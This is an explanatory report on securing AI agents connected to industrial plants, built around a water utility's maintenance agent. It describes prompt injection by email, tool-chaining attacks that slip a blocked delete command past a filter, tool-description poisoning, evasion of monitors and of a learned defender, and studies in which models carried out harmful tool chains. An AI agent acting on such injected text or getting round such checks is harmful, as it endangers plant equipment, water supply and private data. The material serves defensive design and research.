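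Even a correctly labelled value may be wrong. Arunkumar and colleagues give the example of a prediction that a healthy machine has only three operating cycles left. Acting on it would waste money even if every permission and label were in order. Their monitor, ConfGuard, compares each prediction with the machine's recent history. Its central rule is that predicted remaining life can never rise, and can fall by at most one cycle per cycle of use. On a standard turbofan-engine dataset, ConfGuard stopped undetected attacks from hiding an approaching failure, while sending 2.7 percent of normal cases to a person. The utility could use a similar check alongside its labels, for example by comparing each proposed speed with the pump's known range.

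### Writing the policy

The pump rule was easy to write because the utility knew in advance which action it wanted to prevent. An agent's other work is less predictable. Christodorescu and colleagues contrast agents with phone apps, which usually do one fixed job. An app's developer can list the permissions that job requires, and others can inspect the code to check that each one is necessary. An agent has no fixed program to inspect, and its developer doesn't know what users will ask it to do.

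They illustrate the problem with a user who asks an agent to comment on issue 745 on GitLab, a site for managing software projects. The right policy lets the agent only open that issue and write in its comment box. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the policy has to change, but by then the agent may have read untrusted text. Clearing its memory and starting again is safe, but the agent loses what it has learned.

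Users also give instructions in ordinary language. A colleague would understand "do not share sensitive data", but a monitor needs rules that specify exactly which data are sensitive and who may receive them. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* proposes software that translates such instructions into formal rules. A translation would be correct if the rules permitted the same actions as the instruction in every situation the system could reach. The paper acknowledges that nobody can check this directly, because ordinary language is ambiguous, and that any automatic check would be probabilistic. The design therefore removes uncertainty from the monitor, but some remains about whether its rules match what the user meant.

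A correct monitor will enforce a wrong policy as reliably as a right one. If the utility labels its whole document store as trusted, forgetting that contractors upload reports there, a false speed in one of those reports can reach the operator as a trusted value. The pump rule also has a larger gap, because it covers only the tool that proposes settings. The agent could copy "run pump 3 at 100 percent" from an email into a work order, and a crew might carry it out. ConfGuard has a similar gap. It checks how urgent a work order is, but Arunkumar and colleagues report that attacks on some other fields get through.

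The utility could ban untrusted text from work orders, but then the agent could not pass on the contractor's report of a noisy pump. A better rule would let the agent quote the report in a separate field that names the sender, and require trusted values in any field that tells the crew what to do. This rule works because the agent's tools have clear functions and separate fields. It would be much harder to write for an agent that operates a computer through its screen, because the software enforcing the rule may receive only clicks and keystrokes.

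### Usefulness against the guarantee

Training lowers the chance that each attack succeeds, but an attacker can keep trying. If a correct monitor blocks every unconfirmed setting from outside email, the chance of success for that action is zero, however many emails arrive. The attacker then has to find a wrong label, a missing rule or a flaw in the trusted computing base, or deceive the engineer. Tampering with a tool's description might also work, since the planning model reads it. Kolluri and colleagues say that CaMeL, FIDES and PRUDENTIA leave such attacks out of scope.

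How much usefulness the agent loses under a fixed plan depends on the request. A supervisor who wants a summary of the week's mail loses little, because the steps are the same whatever the mail says. But one who tells the agent to deal with whatever is outstanding on pump 3 wants it to decide what to do after reading the mail, which a fixed plan largely prevents. The published figures do not show how much a utility would lose overall. Peters-Gill and colleagues measured attacks on office tasks and lost usefulness on both office and industrial tasks, but neither test included data policies.

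The utility does not need the same protection for everything its agent does. It could apply strict rules to changing pump settings and sending plant data outside the company, and rely on the model's own resistance for internal summaries. For those two actions, the guarantee is probably worth the lost convenience. A rule for one dangerous action is also much easier to write and test than a policy for all of an agent's work. Even if no AI agent were involved, the utility would have good reason to want an engineer's confirmation before changing a pump's speed because of an email.

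## Whether agents should control physical equipment

The maintenance agent can propose a speed for pump 3, but an operator has to enter it on the control screen. The water utility could remove that step by giving the agent an eighth tool, one that writes settings directly into the control system. Government security agencies advise against such a tool unless a person stays involved. Some engineers and researchers think plants should move towards direct control by agents in stages, and a few have already built agents that change settings or restart equipment.

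### Why the agencies urge caution

CISA and its eight partner agencies offer voluntary advice on AI in industrial plants and do not ban language models there. They place these models mainly at levels 4 and 5 of the Purdue model because that is where companies typically use them. Their firmest advice is that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". For other kinds of control, they want companies to limit what AI does without a person in the loop, because a system that acts directly on equipment can make a problem worse before operators notice.

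One argument against letting agents control physical equipment is that they respond too slowly. A language model may need several seconds to answer, far longer than a PLC takes to check a sensor, and a connection to a distant data centre adds to the delay. A model that slow cannot stop a pump in time when the pressure spikes. The delay is a much weaker objection to letting the model choose the pump's speed for the next hour.

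The agencies also doubt that the output is reliable enough. A language model can invent a plausible reading, and developers usually build in some randomness, so the same inputs may produce different answers. A safety engineer wants to show that the pump always stops at a certain pressure, but a run of trials without a failure can't prove this, and the results apply only to similar conditions.

Engineers investigating an equipment failure can read a PLC's program line by line, but they can't trace a language model's decision in the same way, which slows repairs and complicates audits. The agencies consider it unresolved whether current methods of explaining a model's decisions are adequate for industrial plants. Certification is a related obstacle because AI systems may not meet the strict safety standards for critical infrastructure, and the international technical standards for AI mostly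 address office systems.

Operators who rely on AI may also forget how to run the equipment without it, or miss a danger because the AI missed it. The agencies suggest training staff to check the AI's output against other evidence, such as a second sensor, a voltage reading or their own senses. For example, an operator might hear a pump struggling when the agent reports that it is fine.

The last reason is that suppliers now sell some industrial devices with built-in AI that may need an internet connection to work, which gives the plant an outside link that its engineers may never have asked for. The agencies tell companies to ask whether the product can run on site, and to specify when they can switch off the AI features.

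Some of these objections may weaken as models become faster and more accurate and standards bodies write rules for industrial AI. But the loss of manual skill is likely to get worse as agents improve, because operators get little practice running a plant themselves when its agent is almost always right.

The agencies give a modest example of a suitable use, in which a fictional company considers a system that predicts generator failures 30 days in advance to cut downtime by 25 percent. The risk they name is that the company replaces a part too early. A missed failure would cost more, but if the company had kept up its ordinary inspections, it would be no worse off than without the system.

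### The case for closer integration

Many faults are hard to find because the evidence is spread over several systems. Krans and Idzikowski (2026), in *Agentic AI in OT*, describe a factory where someone changes a welder and the electrical noise makes a different machine fail intermittently. An operator looking at the failing machine might take a long time to connect the two events, although both were recorded. In another example, staff treat a change in room temperature as a matter of comfort, but it also distorts the measurements used to check product quality. An agent that can read both sets of data might notice the connection much sooner.

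Krans and Idzikowski work for ACS, a company that designs and builds industrial control systems, so they have a commercial interest in integration. Their argument is still sound, but it mostly supports letting agents read more data. An agent can report that the welder is causing the failures without permission to switch it off.

A second argument is that plants depend on a few specialists. Yuchen Xia and colleagues at the University of Stuttgart point out in *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems* (2026) that conventional automation takes special expertise to operate and complex reprogramming to adapt to a new process. They want people to be able to operate and reconfigure it in ordinary language. Experts are scarce. In a 2026 survey by the SANS Institute, a cyber security training company, 68 percent of respondents said that losing one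 or two key people would delay their response to an incident or put it at severe risk (Hinton, *Could The Plant Run By Hand After A Cyberattack?*, 2026).

An agent could help by making experts' knowledge available to everyone else. It could also hide a shortage of experts, because a company that has an agent may see less reason to train their successors. If the agent then fails in an unusual situation, the company will have neither a working agent nor an expert.

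The best argument for letting agents act is speed. Hinton reports that companies in the survey detected only 41 percent of incidents within 24 hours. In a laboratory test described in Townsend's *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (2026), an attacker's AI agents moved physical equipment within minutes. A defence that waits for someone to read a message could be too slow. The OT Cyber Coalition's *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, a US policy report of November 2026, accordingly includes AI-enabled defences for industrial networks among its aims.

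The two camps disagree less than they first appear to. Krans and Idzikowski expect human oversight to continue in hazardous environments however well an agent performs, because mathematical models that work in normal conditions can fail at physical extremes. They differ from the agencies mainly in their long-term goal, an agent that rewrites control logic in real time, which is far more ambitious than letting an agent adjust a pump's speed.

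### Systems that advise, propose or act

Most agents in industry today only advise. Krans and Idzikowski describe the typical early use as monitoring equipment and flagging anything unusual. For example, an agent might detect that a machine's failures depend on cycles run rather than months elapsed, and recommend changing the maintenance schedule. An operator then reviews the evidence and decides whether to change it. Equipment makers also sell operators predictive models, and CISA notes that some of these forecast changes in an electricity grid's frequency.

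Other designs let the AI propose an action that a person or another program must approve. Rodiles Delgado, Alanis Komiyama and colleagues built language-model agents to help protect small nuclear reactors from cyberattacks (*Human-Aware Multi-Agent Cyber Defense for Distributed Nuclear Operational Technology Systems*). One agent looks for weaknesses with read-only access, and another suggests repairs. The agents work on a simulation separate from any running reactor, and they need explicit authorisation even to change the simulation.

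Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026), in *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents*, use a program as the check instead. They address faults that a plant's fixed logic does not cover, where operators must work out how to reach a safe state without shutting everything down. A language model proposes the recovery steps, and a separate validator tests each one against formal rules or a simulation before any equipment moves. *From Detection to Action* (2026), a related study with funding from the equipment maker ABB, stresses that the model needs to know a lot about the particular plant. The links between equipment, faults, interlocks and operating modes are scattered across many engineering documents, and searching those documents one at a time may not reveal them.

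A validator can catch a proposal that breaks a known rule. It is less dependable when the simulation is wrong, which is most likely during an unusual fault, the situation Vyas and colleagues designed the system to handle. Krans and Idzikowski's warning about physical extremes therefore applies to the validator as well as the agent.

At least one language-model agent has changed settings on real equipment. *Narrow and Deep* (2026) describes an agent for an air-handling plant of the kind that keeps industrial rooms very dry. The plant uses commercial equipment controlled by its own programmable logic controller (PLC), and the agent can change setpoints within fixed limits in runs that allow it to act. The PLC still handles moment-to-moment control, so the model's slowness matters less.

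The same plant shows why an agent needs local knowledge. Its humidity sensors are unreliable below about 5 percent relative humidity, where the plant mostly operates, so its operating rules give priority to a different type of sensor that measures the dew point. An agent without this information could make a series of permitted changes in response to a false reading.

These examples support letting agents read data from many systems and propose actions. They provide much less support for letting agents act, since one air-handling plant is a poor guide to a chemical reactor or a city's water supply. But companies may not wait for better evidence. Krans and Idzikowski report that engineers and operators are already experimenting with AI tools on their own, often without clear rules. In *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first*, Lee (2026) warns that industrial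 companies are adopting AI faster than they are learning to monitor their plants. Lee runs Dragos, which sells such monitoring.

### An agent that restarts a live process

In *Learning Intrusion Response Strategies for OT Systems*, Le and Stadler (2026) of KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Sweden trained an agent to defend a small industrial network with three supervisory computers, two PLCs and two water tanks. The agent decides for itself whether to interrupt a running process. It uses reinforcement learning, in which software learns from the penalties and rewards of its actions. Unlike a language-model agent, it reads no text, so nobody can give it instructions by email.

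In each 30-second interval, the agent sees only six counts of data packets crossing the network or travelling to and from particular machines. It uses these counts to estimate how far an intruder has got, then chooses whether to wait or to reset one supervisory computer, one tank's process, or everything. A reset reboots the machine, renews its credentials and gives it a new network address, but it can also interrupt production.

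The estimate works by Bayes' rule. If *p* is the probability that an attacker has tampered with a tank, *a* is the chance of seeing the latest packet counts if so, and *b* is the chance of seeing them otherwise, the new probability is

p′ = p × a / ( p × a + (1 − p) × b )

If *p* is 5 percent, *a* is 80 percent and *b* is 10 percent, the new probability is about 30 percent. Le and Stadler assign a cost of 10 to each interval in which a tank's process is corrupted. Suppose a reset costs 2, a figure invented for this example. Waiting one more interval would have an expected cost of about 3, so an agent that looked one interval ahead would reset the process. About seven in ten such resets would interrupt a healthy tank.

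That could still be the right decision if an interruption does little harm. But in a real water supply, the harm varies. Restarting a pump matters little when the reservoir is full but may leave homes without water when it is nearly empty. Le and Stadler's model records only whether a process is normal or corrupted, and the penalty for a reset depends only on what the agent resets. They acknowledge that they have not yet considered operational safety, which would restrict what the agent may do.

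The agent performed well within those limits. In *Turn it off and on again, but for critical infrastructure*, Pogorelec (2026) reports that the best version, which tracks 500 guesses about the state of the network, did almost as well as one given the true state. The researchers trained and tested it on a software replica, using traffic from 14 days of attacks, and plan to try it on an industrial test site.

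Pogorelec also points out that the agent's estimates depend on a model of how the attacker behaves. A real intruder may behave differently. An intruder who learned which traffic patterns trigger a reset might even imitate them to make the defender shut down a healthy process. This is the old evasion attack on a machine-learning model, but here no person checks the model's wrong answer before it affects the equipment.

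### Four ways to limit the damage

The way engineers connect an agent to a plant greatly affects what the agent could do if it were mistaken or manipulated. A plant can combine the four designs below.

| Design | What the agent can send into the plant | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One-way data transfer | Nothing | A person acts on bad advice |
| Brokered requests | Requests that a separate service accepts | The service has a flaw or a bad rule |
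| Fixed limits on settings | Any setting within the limits | A permitted setting is wrong for the conditions |
| Independent safety system | Whatever the other controls allow | The system fails, or covers a different hazard |

CISA and its partners prefer "push-based" designs, in which the plant sends out the data the AI needs and the AI has no standing access to the plant network. The strictest version uses a data diode, a hardware link with a transmitter on the plant's side and only a receiver on the other, so no message can travel back. A firewall can also enforce one-way traffic, but an administrator can change its rules by mistake.

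The maintenance agent already gets its sensor history this way. The arrangement is somewhat less convenient for the utility, because the agent can't request a fresh reading or immediately check whether a change has worked. The utility also has to protect the copied data, because a large collection of plant data can help an attacker plan a more precise attack.

A one-way link protects a plant only if there is no other way in. Greig (2026), in *Cyber experts call on CISA to create mandatory federal OT rules*, reports recent attacks on hundreds of water systems in at least 12 US states. Many of the affected devices were on the internet when they never should have been, had default passwords or none, and shared a network with other systems. A utility with these problems should fix them before buying a data diode for its agent.

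In a brokered design, a separate service sits between the agent and the plant. If the agent requests the hourly average pressure at pump 3, the broker fetches the figure with its own credentials, records the exchange and returns only the answer. The agencies recommend brokers for moving data out. A company could build a broker that also carries commands in, but that would create a path into the plant that the agencies' design avoids. The broker would also become part of the trusted computing base, because a flaw in it could expose the equipment.

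Fixed limits are useful once an agent is allowed to change settings. In *Narrow and Deep*, every command goes through one piece of code that the model cannot bypass. The code checks whether the agent is allowed to change that setting, whether the value is in range, and whether a person has recently made a change, which helps prevent the agent from undoing an operator's work. It also limits the size of each step and the total change over time, and enforces a wait between changes. It reads the value back after each change to check that the command took effect, and it records every command, including those it refused.

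Suppose the utility adopts similar rules for pump 3, which an operator has set to 70 percent speed. The agent may set the speed between 60 and 90 percent, in steps of at most 5 points, with 15 minutes between steps and no more than 10 points of change in any hour. The speed may never be more than 15 points from the operator's setting. If the false notice in the vendor's name leads the agent to request 100 percent, the code rejects the request. If an attacker instead makes the agent raise the speed gradually, the pump reaches 75 percent at once, 80 percent after 15 minutes and 85 percent after an hour, which is the highest speed the 15-point limit allows.

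The limits give operators an hour to notice the change, which is much better than a few seconds. But a speed of 85 percent can be within the limits and still be wrong for the day's conditions. If a crew has half closed a valve downstream, even 75 percent might be too fast. Engineers could set narrower limits to allow for this, but the agent could then make fewer useful adjustments.

An independent safety system guards against physical danger without evaluating the agent's request. A simple example is a pressure switch that cuts a pump's power. The agent should have no connection that lets it change the pressure at which the switch trips. Larger systems, called safety instrumented systems, each have their own sensors, logic and means of stopping the equipment.

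A safety system reduces the danger from a careless agent but does not eliminate it. Suppose that bad settings push the pressure in a pipe too high twice a year, and that the safety system fails to respond once in every 100 times. The pipe would then burst once in 50 years on average. If a new agent chose dangerous settings 20 times a year, the pipe would burst once in five years on average with the same safety system.

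The calculation also assumes that the safety system fails independently of everything else. If it used the same pressure sensor as the PLC, one faulty reading could cause both to fail. Attackers have also tried to defeat safety systems directly. The TRITON malware, which Le and Stadler list among notable attacks on industrial systems, targeted the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant. Stopping the equipment can cause harm too. An attacker who can make the agent trigger the pressure limit repeatedly could interrupt the water supply without damaging a pipe.

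### Falling back to manual operation

CISA advises companies to make sure that any process using AI can revert to "traditional automation or manual" operation, and to decide in advance how poor the AI's performance must be before they switch. Survey evidence suggests that many plants could not operate manually for long. The IT Nerd (2026) reports in *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure* that only 15 percent of respondents cited in the OT Cyber Coalition's report said their organisations could fully sustain manual operations beyond 48 hours.

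The figure comes from the SANS survey of 696 people who work in industrial security. Zorz (2026) explains in *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack* that SANS asked whether critical processes could continue safe production by hand for more than 48 hours without central control from SCADA or a similar system. Fifteen percent said they were fully capable, 34 percent said they were partially capable, and 40 percent did not know. The survey therefore doesn't show that 85 percent of plants would fail. The large share of "don't know" answers is still worrying, because a company can hardly rely on a fallback that its own staff can't assess.

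SANS also did not ask about losing an AI agent. If the maintenance agent stopped working, the utility's PLCs would keep starting and stopping pumps, and operators would still have their screens. Staff would have to search their own mail and create their own work orders. Even an agent that changed setpoints, like the one in the air-handling plant, could fail without stopping the PLC. The utility would only need to restore known good settings, because the agent's last change might still be in effect.

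The 15 percent figure matters if a failure spreads beyond the agent. An attacker might use the agent to reach the SCADA system, or the utility might have to shut SCADA down while it investigates. The figure would also matter if a company had come to rely on an agent so much that the older automation no longer ran without it. In those cases 48 hours may not be enough. Hinton reports that 31 percent of the ransomware incidents in the survey shut down a facility or system for eight to 30 days, and another 11 percent for one to three months.

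Senior executives were more confident than the people who would do the work. In a separate SANS survey, all the executives who answered expected production to continue if attackers fully compromised the company's office systems, 38 percent of them indefinitely on isolated control systems and 62 percent for a time on manual controls. The two surveys asked different questions, and SANS did not say how many executives took part, so the size of the gap means little. Zorz also reports that only 58 percent of the executives' emergency exercises require plant managers and frontline staff to take part.

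In 2023, SANS found that 56 percent of organisations had a documented, practised plan for running their control systems in a reduced or manual mode during an incident. Having such a plan is easier than keeping a plant running safely for two days, so the two figures don't show that the ability has declined. All of these answers are self-assessments. Seven security vendors sponsored the 2026 survey, several of which sell tools for monitoring industrial networks.

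Practice seems to help, or at least organisations that practise are more confident. Among those that test their plans every year and include control systems in their wider recovery planning, 46 percent expect to restore their most important facility within a day, compared with 27 percent of all respondents. Only 29 percent test every year, and 16 percent have never held a formal test.

Few plants have yet let language-model agents control equipment, so the survey mostly describes how well people can run it before agents have had much chance to erode their skills. Before giving an agent control of pump settings, a water utility could have the crew that would take over in an emergency run one pumping station by hand for two days. If the crew can't do that now, the utility should not expect them to do it after the agent has run the pumps for a few years.

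## Whether risk grows with the number of tools and connections

An engineer at the water utility could review seven tools by hand. But if the maintenance agent proved useful, its users would soon want it connected to the purchasing system, a weather service and other suppliers' portals. Each connection needs its own credentials, and many connectors would come from different companies. Integration sprawl is the growth of such connectors, credentials and suppliers beyond what anyone has listed or reviewed.

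Agents can easily accumulate tools because many ready-made ones are available. *MalTool* (2026) counts more than 20,000 tools on one marketplace for MCP connectors and more than 934,000 on a marketplace for skills, which are bundles of instructions and scripts for agents. The research suggests that the danger of adding a tool depends mostly on what it can do together with the agent's existing tools and on who supplies it.

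### How safe tools become unsafe together

*Agent Smith in Action* (Zha, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an MCP server, the program at the other end of a connector, that offers two tools. One runs typed commands but blocks dangerous ones, such as deleting files. The other saves text to a file. An attacker who can use both writes the blocked command into a file, then asks the first tool to run that file. The first tool checks only the text of the request, which doesn't contain the blocked command, so the deletion goes ahead.

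Programmers have software that looks for such problems by tracing calls between functions. It would find nothing here because neither tool calls the other. The tools become connected only when a model or a user picks them in sequence.

The same thing can be put in terms of sets. Suppose a company forbids any tool that can both read files and send data over the network. Let *F* be that forbidden pair of abilities, *A* the abilities of a file reader, and *B* those of a tool that fetches web pages. Then

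F ⊄ A and F ⊄ B, but F ⊆ A ∪ B

Two tools can each pass a safety check that an agent holding both would fail. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves more generally that when a forbidden ability depends on having several others at once, two agents that could never reach it separately may reach it together. The proof uses a deliberately small counterexample with three abilities and one rule. This is enough to show that approving components one at a time cannot guarantee that their combination is safe, but it does not show how often real combinations are harmful.

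*Formal Security Analysis of Agent Protocol Composition* (2026) recounts a case from the security company Snyk Labs in which an agent had one connector that fetched web pages and another that converted files to plain text. A user asked for a summary of a page, and hidden instructions on the page led the agent to read a file on the user's computer and send it to the attacker. Each call was valid by itself. The user had agreed to a summary, and the system did not require separate consent to read a local file.

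### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, traced the problem to the combination of access to private data, exposure to text an attacker could have written, and a way to send data out. Anyone who gets text to an agent with all three can make it steal data. EchoLeak, the attack on Microsoft's Copilot, exploited all three. Suppliers usually fix such flaws by closing the route the data took out, but Willison points out that they can't do this for a customer who combines tools from several sources, because no supplier sees the whole combination.

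A single tool can supply all the ingredients. Willison gives the example of the GitHub MCP server, which could read public comments that anyone could write, open private code, and publish changes where outsiders could see them, so an agent with only this connector was already exposed.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the idea into a design rule. Until someone finds a reliable way to detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

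- A: it processes untrustworthy inputs
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data
- C: it changes something or communicates externally

An agent that needs all three must be supervised, either by a person who approves its actions or by another reliable check that validates them. An agent may also change configuration partway through its work. For example, it could browse the internet first, then lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems.

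Meta's third property is broader than Willison's. Willison is concerned with theft, so his property covers only whether data can get out. Meta's also covers changes that stay inside the company, which at a water utility may do more harm than theft.

The maintenance agent has all three properties. An operator decides on each of its pump proposals, so those already meet the condition for supervision, but its emails and work orders don't. The utility could have a supervisor approve them, or allow emails only to a list of known contractors. It could also stop the agent from reading outside mail, but then the agent would miss the contractor's message about the noisy pump.

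Meta acknowledges that the rule does not cover an agent's mistakes or excessive permissions, and that a design that follows it can still fail if a user confirms a warning without reading it.

### Counting the maintenance agent's paths

The three ingredients give a way to count the paths an attack could take through an agent. Some of the maintenance agent's tools appear in more than one column.

| Tool | Brings in outside text | Holds private data | Sends or acts |
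|---|---|---|---|
| Mailbox | Yes | Yes | |
| Document store | Yes | Yes | |
| Sensor history | | Yes | |
| Vendor portal | Yes | | Yes |
| Email | | | Yes |
| Work orders | | | Yes |
| Pump proposals | | | Yes |

A path takes one tool from each column, and the same tool may fill two places, which gives 3 × 3 × 4 = 36 paths. The false notice in the pump vendor's name used one of these paths. It arrived through the mailbox, and the agent then read the sensor history and sent the readings out by email.

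If the utility adds a connector to a messaging service that it shares with contractors, the connector joins the first and third columns because it brings in outside text and can send text out. The number of paths rises from 36 to 4 × 3 × 5 = 60, an increase of two-thirds, while the number of tools rises by only a seventh. A unit converter would add no paths because it belongs in no column. Disconnecting the vendor portal from the original agent would halve the count from 36 to 2 × 3 × 3 = 18.

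The number of possible call sequences grows faster than the number of tools. An agent with seven tools can make 7 × 7 × 7 = 343 different sequences of three calls if it can use the same tool more than once, and an eighth tool raises this to 512. Most of these sequences are harmless or pointless. Adding a harmless unit converter also increases the count as much as adding a messaging service does, so the count is a poor guide to danger.

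The 36 paths also leave out shorter routes in which the agent touches no private data, such as an email that can lead directly to a bad work order. Three sources of outside text and four tools that send or act give 12 of these routes. A reviewer at the utility would want to look at both lists.

### Why a count is not a probability

These figures tell the utility how much there is to review. They don't tell it how likely an attack is to succeed. Xie, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition*, split the risk of a path into two parts:

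r = a × q

The risk of a path is *a* × *q*, where *a* is the probability that the agent follows the path in a given situation and *q* is the probability that harm results if it does. If the agent follows a path one time in five, and harm results half of those times, the risk is 10 percent. Another path may have a risk close to zero.

Even if the utility knew every *r*, it could not simply add them up, because the same email might succeed on several paths or fail on all of them. The chance that at least one path leads to harm lies between two limits:

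largest r ≤ chance of any harm ≤ sum of all r

If each of the 36 paths had a 0.1 percent risk in a given month, the agent's total risk for that month would be between 0.1 and 3.6 percent. With 60 such paths, the upper limit would rise to 6 percent and the lower limit would stay at 0.1 percent. Adding paths therefore raises the maximum possible risk, but it may barely change the actual risk.

Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *When Safe Skills Collide*, measured how far a count of risky combinations can overstate the danger. An automatic scanner examined all 211,575 pairs of 651 skills that had each passed a safety check. It flagged 22.25 percent of the pairs because their combined abilities matched a forbidden pattern, such as reading files and sending data. A person, helped by two language models, then checked a sample of 200 matches. Weighted for how common each pattern was, an estimated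 18.2 percent of the matches were real risks, or about 14,000 in a single registry. A scanner that examined one skill at a time would have missed all of them.

In tests by Wang and colleagues, the installed skills determined what an agent could do, but whether it acted on a risky combination depended on the model's disposition. The researchers asked several models to download a program and run it, with skills installed that made this possible. Claude Haiku 4.5 started the task in all 39 trials and finished it in 36. Claude Opus 4.7 stopped after the download, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused. When the researchers kept the request the same and varied only the skills, compliance was highest with no skills installed.

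### Experiments on harmful chains

In *STAC*, Li, He and colleagues (2025) built 483 attacks, each a chain of two to six tool calls in which every call but the last looks harmless. In one, the attacker asks the agent to compress an important document, then to delete the original because the compressed copy is enough, and finally to clear out old compressed files, which destroys the only remaining copy. Across eight models from 2024 and 2025, the attacks succeeded 91.2 percent of the time on average.

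Two features of the experiment raise that figure. The attacker was the agent's own user, who could give it orders directly, rather than an outsider writing emails. The researchers also wrote the early part of each conversation, so the agent appeared to have already completed the harmless steps. On 390 of the cases, asking outright for the final step worked 72.8 percent of the time, compared with 95.1 percent for the full chain. The chain therefore strengthened an attack that usually worked without it. On real MCP tools, where the attacker could not see the files in advance, the success rate against GPT-4.1 was 35.5 percent with a prepared chain and 12.5 percent when the attacker had to improvise.

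Instructing the agent to weigh harms and benefits before each tool call cut the attack's success rate against GPT-4.1 from 87.4 to 58.6 percent on the attacker's first try at the final step. By the third try, the rate had risen to 86.7 percent.

Xie and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of combining skills by running the same skills separately and together. In one set of tests, a skill that only finds things passed a target to one that acts on them. Attacks succeeded up to 33.6 percent of the time with both skills and almost never with either alone. In another set, an advisory note from one skill contained no instructions but still influenced a decision that should have needed formal approval. The share of risky requests the agent approved rose from 15.7 to 27.0 percent. At the utility, a contractor's report that calls a higher pump speed "acceptable" could have the same effect.

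Chains like these also exist in published connectors. Zha and colleagues scanned 10,121 MCP servers with 90,200 tools, and their software reported 8,422 possible harmful chains. The researchers reproduced 19 of the 20 chains they tried from a sample of 100 servers. They could not get the same effect from the last tool alone in any of the 19. The scan covered only chains within a single server, so it would miss chains between different suppliers' connectors.

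This evidence shows that combinations of tools can be dangerous, but not that ten tools are more dangerous than five. *MCP-SafetyBench* (Zong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested that more directly by connecting GPT-4.1 to two, three and then four servers for a set of financial tasks. The attack success rate rose from 43.40 to 45.28 to 47.17 percent, but the set has only 53 cases, so each increase represents one more successful attack. In the main experiment, the same model had a rate of 54.72 percent on the same kind of task, so ordinary differences between runs or set-ups may be larger than the effect of adding servers. The agent also completed more of its tasks with four servers than with two.

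*SEAL* (2026) found the opposite for one kind of attack. A malicious tool was tuned against a small model, Qwen-2.5-7B, that had three tools to choose from. The attack weakened as more tools were added, and with 20 it never worked. After the malicious tool was tuned again on larger sets, it succeeded about 67 percent of the time with 20 tools. Extra tools were therefore much less of an obstacle to an attacker who had prepared for them.

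None of these studies isolates the effect of the number of tools on risk. To do that, researchers would have to add tools without adding any new kind of access, keep the model and tasks the same, and let the attacker adapt to each number of tools. Until someone runs that experiment, a utility has no sound basis for a rule such as "no more than ten tools per agent".

### Tools that compete to be chosen

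With a larger collection of tools, the agent has to choose between tools that seem to do the same job, a problem that a small collection largely avoids. It chooses by reading their names and descriptions, which their suppliers write.

*ToolTweak* (2025) repeatedly rewrote one tool's name and description to make it more attractive. Agents then chose it about 82 percent of the time when the attacker could see the competing tools, and about 60 percent when the attacker knew little about them. In *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026), a plausible business-like name alone drew an average of 39 percent of agents' calls to a malicious tool, and a persuasive description drew 59 percent. The models differed widely, and with the name alone the rate was 55 percent for one and 12 percent for another.

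Zong and colleagues tested attacks that use look-alike tools, whose names resemble those of trusted tools. These attacks succeeded 22 percent of the time against the most resistant of 13 models and 78 percent of the time against the least resistant. A general warning to put safety first raised the success rate of look-alikes by 9 percentage points and of persuasive descriptions by 7. The warning was about dangerous commands and requests for passwords, which look-alike tools don't display.

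Suppose the utility connects a second pump vendor's portal, which also offers a tool called "check pump limits" and describes it as the most accurate source for all makes of pump. The agent might use it for the first vendor's pumps and get the wrong maximum speed. A list of approved tools would not prevent this if both tools were on it. The utility could avoid the conflict by writing the descriptions itself and naming the makes that each tool covers.

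### Suppliers and their credentials

Every connector also makes a company's security depend partly on someone outside it. In August 2025, attackers used stolen access tokens from Drift, Salesloft's chat assistant for sales websites, to copy records from customers' Salesforce accounts. According to Google's threat analysts, the theft took place between 8 and 18 August and may have affected more than 700 organisations. The attackers searched the copied records for further credentials, such as passwords and cloud access keys. Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled the tokens on 20 August.

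Customers had given Drift standing permission to read their Salesforce records, so the thieves could use Drift's tokens to read them too, without deceiving a language model or finding a flaw in Salesforce. A few of the tokens also opened Google email accounts that customers had connected to Drift. If the maintenance agent's supplier stored the utility's mailbox credentials on its own servers, a break-in there would expose the mail even if the agent never misread a message.

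A connector can also become malicious after users have accepted it. In September 2025, Koi Security reported on postmark-mcp, a connector that let agents send messages through the email service Postmark. An independent developer had published it, and its first 15 versions worked as advertised. The next version secretly copied every outgoing message to the developer. At the utility, such an update would leak every legitimate email the agent sent. The 36 paths don't include this attack because they all begin with outside text that misleads the model, while this leak occurs even when the model works correctly.

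In 2026, Zha and colleagues found an exploitable flaw in a widely used connector for controlling a web browser. The initial response was that the problem was outside the scope of security reports, but a later update fixed the same unsafe handling of file locations. The researchers had also shown that a chain of ordinary browsing, clicking and uploading functions could disclose a file. They worked on copies in an isolated environment, so the case shows that such an attack is possible, not that one has occurred. It suggests that when each function behaves as designed, it can be hard to assign responsibility for the result of combining them.

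Many connectors get little upkeep. *Exposed by Design* (2026) tested MCP servers that were reachable from the internet. Of the running servers it audited, 91.8 percent did not use OAuth, the standard way to grant and withdraw access. Some may have had other protection, and a server that offers only public information may need none. But 687 tools on the servers let anyone run commands on the machine. Within about three days, 41.6 percent of the servers had disappeared, and such short-lived suppliers are hard for a company to review.

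The number of suppliers affects risk more directly. Suppose, for illustration, that each supplier has a 2 percent chance of a serious break-in during a year and that break-ins are independent. The chance of at least one break-in is then about 10 percent with five suppliers and about 33 percent with 20. Real break-ins are not fully independent, since suppliers share hosting companies and software, but adding a supplier almost never lowers the total risk. A second connector from the same supplier may add little to this risk if both connectors depend on the same servers.

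### Agents that copy one another

An agent may also be connected to other agents. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 66 studies and found that most experiments tested single agents, with much less evidence on groups. The largest recent experiment on groups was about cheating rather than attacks.

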